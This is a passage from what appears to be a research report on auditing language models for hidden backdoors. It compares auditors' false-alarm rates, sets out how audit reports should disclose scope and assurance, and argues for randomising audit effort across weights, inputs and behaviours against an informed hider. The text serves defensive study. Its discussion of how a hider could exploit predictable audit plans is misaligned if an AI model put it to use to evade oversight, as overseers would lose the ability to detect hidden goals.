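| Astra: no decision | 27% | 99% | 1.4% |
| Opus 5.5: edited | 56% | 2% | 60% |
| Opus 5.5: clean | 41% | 93% | 2.3% |

Astra never called a model clean, but its failure to decide was stronger evidence that a model was clean than Opus 5.5's verdict of "clean". An outcome's strength as evidence depends on how often it occurs in backdoored models and in clean ones, whatever the auditor calls it. This also applies to unresolved leads, so an auditor should measure how often they occur in models known to be clean.

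The rates apply only to one family of edits in versions of three base models. Astra's false-alarm rate is based on one false alarm in 103 clean models. The true rate could be as high as 4.5% (at 95% confidence), in which case only 46% of alarms would be correct.

If the auditor confirms a backdoor, rejecting the model is safer than repairing it. Reese and colleagues describe completely removing a backdoor without harming normal performance as an unsolved problem.

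### What the report should disclose

*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that audit reports state their scope, their level of assurance, and what they left out and why, including any limits on resources. The lowest of its four assurance levels typically involves a few weeks' work on one system, and audits at the lower two levels are less likely to catch deliberate deception. After two weeks' work, this auditor should therefore claim only limited assurance, despite having more access to the model than the lowest level normally requires.

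*Audit Cards* (2025), a template for reporting AI evaluations, lists the compute, time and money available among the details to report. Backdoor auditors should also report how they divided these resources among the places they searched. Readers need the number of passes planned and completed in each place, the methods used, the assumed detection probabilities and their source, the false-alarm rate, and any unresolved leads. They also need to know which kinds of backdoor the audit could not have found.

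The report should give detection probabilities for the plan the auditor drew. If the draw produced two passes over the weights, two over the inputs and six over the behaviours, the chance of detection was 75%, 64% and 74% respectively. The figure of 0.714 is the detection probability before the draw. A reader who suspects the hider used the inputs should rely on the 64%, which leaves a 1.9% chance of a backdoor after a clean result.

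An auditor can safely publish the probability of each plan, but should withhold the exact scenarios and components if another audit might use them. In ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, Canada's AI safety institute asks evaluators to state what they are testing for and in what context. According to AISI, the institute also supports withholding sensitive details such as adversarial prompts.

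### Whether anyone has tested such a plan

No published audit plan or standard appears to state how an auditor should divide effort among weights, inputs and behaviours, or how any auditor has done so. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), from an international network of government AI institutes, tells evaluators to weigh thoroughness against cost. But it covers automated tests of ability and leaves out adversarial testing and tests of how a model tends to behave.

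It also appears that no study has directly compared ways of dividing a whole budget for backdoor audits. Sheshadri and colleagues compared tools given to the same agent, but not ways of dividing a budget among those tools. Exercises with human teams can't easily provide this comparison because they are hard to repeat. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), which used ten models and one auditing team, couldn't estimate detection rates for this reason.

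*Uncovering the Tells* (2026) is the closest comparison, though it concerns a different kind of audit, which checks whether particular documents were in a model's training data. It tests ways of choosing which tokens to examine. An ideal rule, using full knowledge of which tokens were relevant, needed about a ninth of the budget that uniform sampling needed, and the best practical rule came close to that. But only about a tenth of the tokens were relevant, and no opponent chose which ones.

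*DepthBenchCAD* (2026) gives less reason to optimise the division closely. It compares checking fewer computer-aided design programs thoroughly with checking more of them lightly. No single depth was always best, and adjusting depth and coverage together didn't consistently beat a good fixed depth. Similarly, in the running example, a nearly even split does almost as well as the best plan when the odds are known.

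The difference should be larger against an informed hider. The best nearly even split, with three passes on the weights, three on the inputs and four on the behaviours, guarantees only a 0.590 chance of finding the backdoor, compared with 0.714 for the random mixture. If those figures are right, an experiment with about 230 independent audits under each plan would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. This is feasible, since Sheshadri and colleagues ran 896 audits with each set of tools. The experiment would need enough different models to keep the audits reasonably independent, and a hider who knew the mixture's probabilities but not which allocation was drawn.
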